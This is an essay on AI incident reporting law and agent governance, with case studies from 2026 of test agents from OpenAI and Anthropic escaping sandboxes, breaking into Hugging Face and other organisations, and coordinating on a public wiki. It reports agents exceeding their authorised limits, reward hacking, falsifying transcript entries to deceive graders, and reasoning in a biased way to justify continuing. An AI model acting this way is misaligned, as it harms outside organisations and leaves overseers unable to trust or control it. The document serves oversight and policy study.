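# Whether AI governance keeps pace with AI agents, and what incident reporting should require

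## AI agents, incidents and the parts of a reporting duty

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It uses tools and acts on other computers with little human direction. In 2026, agents being tested at several AI laboratories reached outside companies and government websites without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public often learned of such events weeks or months later.

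Incident reporting means telling a public authority about accidents and close calls under fixed rules. It is long established in aviation, healthcare and heavy industry but new in AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some reporting, AI companies have made their own promises, and standards bodies have published advice. Whether these measures keep pace with AI agents depends on what counts as an incident, who must report to whom, and how fast the technology changes.

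### How an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It instead describes agents by two measures. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. A coding agent that may list file names but must ask before opening a file is low on both measures, while one that browses the web, writes code, tests it and releases it without asking is high on both.

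A chatbot's wrong answer comes from a single exchange, and a person usually has to act on it before anything happens. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on comments from 23 experts to name three ways in which agents differ. An agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory lookups. The agent changes things outside itself, such as the operating system it runs on or a service it connects to. And it may consist of several models, or contain other AI systems. They concede that none of these traits is strictly unique to agents, but say they are much more pronounced in them.

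A small error in such a sequence can affect many later steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents one stock figure and then reorders far too much or too little because of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine no longer worked. When several agents interact, there may be no faulty step to find. In IMDA's example, pricing agents at rival firms observe one another's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to.

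A screenshot is often enough to document a chatbot's mistake, but investigating an agent's mistake requires a record of its actions and preferably its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack both, because companies contribute voluntarily and withhold sensitive material. Testing before release does not fill the gap, because agents combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run, and the conditions behind a failure may never have arisen in testing. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore treat reporting as a basic way to discover new risks.

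### Incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system underlies the EU's AI Act, spent over 18 months on its definition of an incident. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- injury or damage to people's health;
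- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Harm that has happened separates the one from the other.

Three US agencies drew the line elsewhere in October 2026: NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology; the NSA, or National Security Agency; and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They wrote for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. Harm to an outsider is not necessary. ("SI" stands for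 "super intelligence", which federal agencies now have to write for AI under an executive order of September 2026, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains. It implies nothing about how able the system is.)

An event can be an incident under one definition but not the other. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, explores another company's server and leaves without doing damage. The US agencies would count this as a control incident, but the OECD would probably count it only as a hazard, unless someone could show a breach of protected rights. Now suppose a criminal hides instructions in a web page (a technique called prompt injection), and an agent follows them and sends out customers' private data. The OECD would very likely count this as an incident, but the US agencies would not count it as a control incident, because they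 treat an action that an attacker prompted as "instructed".

Older cybersecurity definitions fit AI agents even worse. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), summarising responses to a NIST request for comment, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both found existing federal definitions unsuited to cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Those definitions depend largely on access being "without lawful authority", but an agent with valid credentials has a kind of authority.

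An agent incident here means an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or go beyond what its operator authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. One event can be both. The uninvited visit to the server is an agent incident because it was unauthorised, and it is also a near miss because it did no damage. NIST, NSA and CISA use "near-miss" more narrowly, for an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

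### Report, notification, disclosure

Three audiences may need to hear about an agent incident, for different reasons. A report goes to a public authority, which can compare it with others and step in. A notification goes to the affected person or organisation, who may need to change passwords and check systems. Disclosure goes to the public. A developer can do any one of these without the other two, so the US agencies give each audience its own practice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these practices, including the advice to notify third parties whose systems an agent exploited to reach another target. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also distinguish a formal report about a qualifying event from "information sharing", the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among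 developers, researchers and governments.

Any duty to report has six parts. Several of the examples below come from *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). It proposes that developers first write a "national security case", a set of claims about why a system is safe to deploy.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events count | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case |
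| Who reports | Which organisation carries the duty | The provider of a high-risk AI system, under the EU's AI Act |
| To whom | Which authority receives the report | The EU's AI Office, for the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| Deadline | How long the reporter has, and from when | 24 hours after discovery of the incident |
| Content | What the report must contain | A timeline, and a log of the agent's actions |
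| What follows | What the authority does next | It coordinates containment, then investigates the cause |

A weak part of a reporting duty can make a strong part ineffective. The 24-hour deadline in that proposal starts at discovery, so a developer that takes two months to notice what its agent did can report to the authority two months and a day after the event and still comply. The time between an event and when the developer learns of it is the detection lag, and no reporting deadline that runs from discovery can shorten it.

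### Promises, statutes and guidance

Companies' own safety policies are one of three kinds of framework that set rules for agents. They are voluntary, and the company can rewrite them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did find a commitment to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the second of Anthropic's safety levels. That commitment depends on what a model can do, so an agent incident would not trigger it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these findings describe its voluntary commitments before that year's incidents.

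Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law determines which models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that an agent's risk depends instead on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. They also object that a reporting duty that falls only on developers will miss incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot see what goes wrong on other people's machines.

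Voluntary guidance has come closest to addressing agents specifically. Singapore launched an early example on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from its digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organisations to stop an agent's work and call a supervisor when the agent attempts unauthorised access, to log each step, and to keep those logs where nobody can delete them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is optional, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

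IMDA acknowledges that people cannot watch every agent all the time. One of its case studies is Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles every internal IT request. About 60% of the tickets, the low-risk and reversible ones, go through without an engineer. The user confirms the result, and a reviewer later audits a sample. This seems reasonable for password resets, but an error the user overlooks goes undetected until the next audit, and remains undetected if the sample does not include it.

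American work on agents began in earnest a month after Singapore's launch, when NIST published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* on 17 February 2026. The agency promised to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Its request for comment on agent security drew over 500 responses, according to slides from its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE (2026). The practices on control incidents followed on 16 October. Eleven days later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for giving each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. This would be very useful to an investigator who wants to know whose agent did something. However, Biometric Update reports that NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not satisfy all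 ten principles.

NIST plans to revise its main manual on incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible new part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

It is hard to judge how much the voluntary practices will matter. A lawyer writing in National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct in contracts and lawsuits, and may well be right. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices do include notifying affected parties, but victims cannot insist on this because it is voluntary. The practices also exclude prompt injection, which is a common way for agents to end up harming people.

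### How fast agents are changing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Its "50% time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a sixtyfold rise in 29 months. The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 on, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

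These numbers are based on success in only half of attempts, which is a low standard for work that anyone depends on. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it considers higher estimates unreliable with its current tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, applied a stricter version of the measure (success in 80% of attempts) to cybersecurity tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of about eight months.

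How agents are used is harder to observe than what they can do. The *2025 AI Agent Index* lists the domains in which organisations deploy agents among the basic questions that have no clear public answer. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, approached the question indirectly, by counting the tools available to agents. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that lets an agent connect to a calendar, a browser or a payment service through tools that developers publish openly. Stein collected 177,436 of these tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

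UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* summarises the study's results. Within about a year, the number of public tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads from 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that let an agent take action, rather than read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months. Software and IT work accounts for 90% of downloads. Finance is small by comparison but growing. The number of connectors that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

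Downloads don't measure how many agents are in use, and the count omits anything companies build privately, so these figures show the direction of growth better than its size. Meta released Muse, a system for agents, in September 2026, and Matias and Zhang put it at over four million users by early October. As agents spread, more of the organisations with something to report will be deployers, which use an AI system but may not have built it.

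Legislation runs on a slower clock. As an illustration only, suppose that the length of task agents can manage doubles every four months, and that a law takes effect a year after its signing. Three doublings fit in before the law applies at all, and six before the end of its first year in force:

24 months ÷ 4 months = 6 doublings, and 2⁶ = 64

An agent that could manage a one-hour task on the day of signing would then manage a 64-hour task, which is more than a working week and a half. If the doubling time were seven months, the growth would instead be about elevenfold, and if it were 89 days, nearly three-hundredfold. These figures do not measure danger, and the trend may not hold.

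### Four tests of keeping pace

Rapid progress in AI agents does not by itself make a law obsolete. A duty to report unauthorised access within a day works as well for a 64-hour task as for a one-hour task, provided somebody notices the access. It is therefore better to judge case by case whether governance keeps pace, using four questions.

A rule counts as existing only if it binds the organisation concerned on the date of the event. Promises, bills and statutes not yet in force do not count.

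A law may apply to a company but not cover what its agent did, for example because the law requires a report only when someone is injured, or because the model was only being tested.

Whether the information arrives in time depends on both the detection lag and the legal deadline. An affected company gains little from a report that meets the deadline if the break-in happened two months earlier.

The recipient of an incident report should be able to act on it. An authority needs the power to request more logs and staff who understand them. If an agent entered a company's systems, the company needs to know which ones and when.

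## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on a German wiki

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed, shut the agents out and told the public on 16 July, but did not know who had built them. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced it the next day. In a second case, agents that outside researchers attribute to OpenAI filled an obscure German wiki with thousands of messages between May and July. The public did not learn of this until September.

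The most detailed account of the break-in is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI had an interest in how the break-in was portrayed, but it admits several of its own failures, and Hugging Face and METR provide some independent checks on its account.

### The test and the earlier warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, the agent had to use one specified security flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on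 GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. An agent that cannot solve a problem properly may look for another way to score, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing systems outside its task.

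OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
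| 5 July | Agents had knocked out the service that supplies them with software packages, and had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

On 26 May, agents had also found six users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

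OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The warnings also complicate any reporting deadline that runs from discovery. An internal team knew in May that agents had reached the internet, and on-call staff knew in June about a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance in early July. A reporting law would have to specify whose knowledge counts as discovery.

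### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, within a day of the tests resuming. They exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in the package service that OpenAI had just rebuilt. Later that day an agent started a new message board inside the same service, and others soon found it. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their exercises.

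On 9 July agents took control of a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone, and used it as their base for the attack. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. They went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

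The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. On 13 July an agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a live product.

The harm to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and some records of search queries. A Hugging Face employee says in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed.

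The attack also involved organisations other than Hugging Face. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, and that it would notify the services' owners directly. It said this 15 days after the attack ended and eight days after linking the attack to its own agents. One of the services still appears in the August report only as "Organization 1".

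### How each company found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a pattern in its security alerts, which it was sorting with a language model. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

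On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion, advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. The first report to a public authority therefore came from the victim, which could not name the developer.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were now attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. At that point they still saw no connection to Hugging Face.

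The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. During its own investigation, it had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service, a clue to the attacker's identity that it apparently could not interpret until OpenAI contacted it.

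OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would count as very prompt under a 24-hour deadline that runs from discovery. But by the time OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, they had been on the internet for 12 days, and Hugging Face had ended the break-in a week earlier without OpenAI's help.

### Where the dates differ

Published accounts put the start of the attack on 8, 9 or 11 July, depending on which event they count as the start. OpenAI starts its account on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July, starts with the first action the company could recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts that action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last one at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Both companies say the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

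A smaller disagreement concerns timing in the outside sandbox. Hugging Face dates the first root-level command (one with full control of the machine) to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, and Dubach uses that time in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI says agents first ran code in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30. If both times refer to the same machine, as seems likely, the companies' accounts differ by about four and a half hours. The difference does not affect the rest of the sequence.

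Sources differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on what OpenAI had released by early August. OpenAI's later and fuller report gives 17 July, which is the better date to use.

The companies' descriptions changed too. On 21 July OpenAI said the models involved included "an even more capable pre-release model", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. A week later OpenAI called that model an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Hugging Face edited its timeline to make clear that the agents had compromised a Modal customer, not Modal itself. Dubach sees nothing wrong with such changes as long as companies date and explain them. That seems right, and it suggests that an early incident report should be treated as a draft to be updated.

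For several weeks, though, outsiders had little information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The full report came 36 days after the first announcement.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

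For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a much broader set. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. To test whether the data was complete, they looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

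Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text), far more than three people could read. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. The model made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

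They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents divided up the work, and a few acted as coordinators. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the group. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but nearly all of those active at the time took part.

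Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had presented the attack as part of an attempt to cheat on the test, and OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They didn't submit these flags because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

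METR's explanation is probably better, because it draws on what the agents wrote as they worked, whereas Hugging Face could see only which files they opened. Dubach notes that Hugging Face itself later toned down its wording about answer keys. The difference matters little for reporting, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines either way. Investigators took a month to establish the motive, so a reporting duty that depended on an agent's motive would be very hard to apply in the first few days.

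In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents falsified entries to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the agents were developing the technique to deceive an automated grader. Investigators would rely on the same transcripts, so falsified entries could mislead them too.

The scope left out a good deal. OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the attack on its own infrastructure on 19 July. The investigators did not examine:

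- how this behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a broader pattern;
- whether agents used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how OpenAI handled its own investigation, and whether its planned fixes are adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

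METR's work is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it is not evidence about whether OpenAI should have noticed earlier, which matters more to a regulator. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of that. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. This lack of independent evidence is one reason some people want independent investigations to be compulsory.

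### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that had been largely dormant. According to Willison, agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and deleted them as spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped suddenly on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

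The agents used the wiki much as others used the message board inside OpenAI, to share test answers and ways around the restrictions on their internet access. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that some posts discussed how to attack the wiki itself and impersonate its moderators.

Outside researchers came across the messages in late August and published their study on 4 September. Reports give different figures because they count different things. TechSpot reports that the researchers reconstructed around 18,000 posts, while their published dataset lists 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names. Other reports mention 3,700 names. None of these figures is the number of agents, because the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

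The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they worked from public traces. Agents identified themselves in their posts as OpenAI's, but that is weak evidence on its own because anybody can type a company's name into a wiki. The network addresses are better evidence. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* reports that 98.5% of the edits came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which is consistent with OpenAI's involvement but does not establish it, because Azure has many customers. The paper also lists 33 addresses attributable to OpenAI, which is more specific evidence.

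Evidence from inside OpenAI considerably strengthens the attribution. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving notes for one another on its package service from 12 May, the day after the first wiki edits. Several people at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. It is very unlikely that another company's agents started doing the same thing on a public wiki in the same month while claiming to be OpenAI's.

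OpenAI's own position is less clear. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that the company has acknowledged transparency failures and that the EU is investigating. The entry is weak evidence, and acknowledging poor transparency does not mean accepting the researchers' attribution or figures. It lists no points that OpenAI accepts or disputes.

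The study may also conflict with OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI gives 26 May as the date of the earliest confirmed file that its agents wrote to an external platform, but if the researchers are right, agents were already writing to DseWiki on 24 May. OpenAI may not count a wiki edit as a file, or it may not have known about the wiki when it wrote its 38-page report, which does not mention DseWiki.

### Two routes to discovery

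| | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The company's own security monitoring, within about two days of the break-in | A moderator, nine days after the first edit, who took it for spam |
| Main evidence | Private server logs | The wiki's public edits |
| Who identified OpenAI | OpenAI, after comparing credentials with Hugging Face | Outside researchers |
| Time from the break-in or first edit until the public heard of OpenAI's role | 10 days | 103 days |

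The wiki's moderator had been cleaning up the agents' activity since early June, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is not quite right to state that nobody noticed it until late August. But a moderator who deletes spam has no particular reason to suspect an AI laboratory, and no obvious person to call. Even Hugging Face, which had a security team, detailed logs and outside forensic specialists, could not name the developer until OpenAI contacted it.

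Affected companies and researchers can both miss incidents. A company can look for intruders only in its own systems, and many companies keep worse logs than Hugging Face does. Researchers can study only what agents leave in public. If the agents on DseWiki had used a private site, or if somebody had deleted the pages for good, researchers might have found nothing.

If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI would probably still have found part of it, because an attack on OpenAI's own systems set off an alert on 19 July that led responders to Hugging Face's credentials within a day. But Hugging Face would have heard about the intrusion a week later than it did, and the agents might have kept their access throughout that week.

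It is less certain that the public would have heard anything. The best guide is how OpenAI handled the earlier events. It promptly told JFrog about the flaw in its software, so JFrog could fix it. But OpenAI did not publicly describe the improvised message boards, or its agents' use of other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, until August, when it already had to explain the July break-in. It might well not have disclosed an attack that no victim had announced.

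Without the researchers, the public would not have known about the wiki case, even if OpenAI had noticed it at the time. Willison suspects that it did, because he presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June when OpenAI shut the agents down. That is a guess, and the test may simply have ended.

### Later findings and OpenAI's changes

On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced the agents to 12 further websites. Agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. They had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and those requests left their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

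These intrusions were small, and most of the site owners would have had no reason to investigate them. But the person whose access key appeared in the Vanderbilt log needed to know, because anyone could have copied the key. A developer that searches its own records can find such people much more reliably than volunteers can.

The legal consequences remain unsettled. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he did not believe OpenAI had acted with malicious intent. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet.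 The threat of charges gives developers a reason to prevent such events, but also a reason to say as little as possible about them.

OpenAI took its first measures quickly. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since tightened the limits on its research systems' internet access.

The change most relevant to reporting is that OpenAI is extending automated review of agents' chains of thought beyond internal coding work, its previous focus, to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. If the staff on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after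 it knew what to look for. If the estimate is even roughly right, the alert could have come early enough to prevent the break-in.

Faster detection does not guarantee that OpenAI will tell anyone outside the company about an incident. Its plan also includes rules on who may pause a test, isolate a system or coordinate notifications to affected parties "where appropriate". The plan sets no deadline for those notifications and does not commit OpenAI to reporting to a public authority, so for now any firm obligation to do either has to come from the law.

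## What Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about their own tests

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar events. It found three break-ins within a day or so and a fourth in August. A wider search turned up milder cases, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. The police and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into did not know about the incidents until Anthropic told them.

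### The July review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, the models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, like those in OpenAI's ExploitGym, and had a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment, provided by a contractor called Irregular, was connected. The models also ran without the filters that block misuse in Anthropic's released products.

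Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and when the model could not reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one. It took credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. To open its PyPI account, the model had needed an email address. It first tried to sign up for one with a phone number, and looked for money to pay for the number in several ways. When those failed, it found a free email provider.

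In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach before publishing had not noticed anything.

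That response was quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. US Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic largely concedes this in its post, which lists real-time monitoring of test logs among the measures that would have exposed the problem sooner.

The review was also less complete than readers might assume from the figure of 141,006. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while assembling material for METR, and disclosed on 9 September that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Casar had asked a week earlier whether the company could confirm that there were only three incidents.

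The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally broke its target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times but had no way to. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, gained administrator access, changed system settings and viewed one person's private information.

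Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It provides much better evidence than the July review did that Anthropic's records contain no other serious case, but it still depends on one of the company's own models having read the transcripts correctly.

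### How much the wrong connection explains

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). It argued that the models had been told everything around them was simulated, and so treated real companies as part of the exercise. It based this argument on the models' chains of thought, which often referred to the internet as a simulation.

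Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September. It now thinks that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. In its new assessment, Anthropic blames the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

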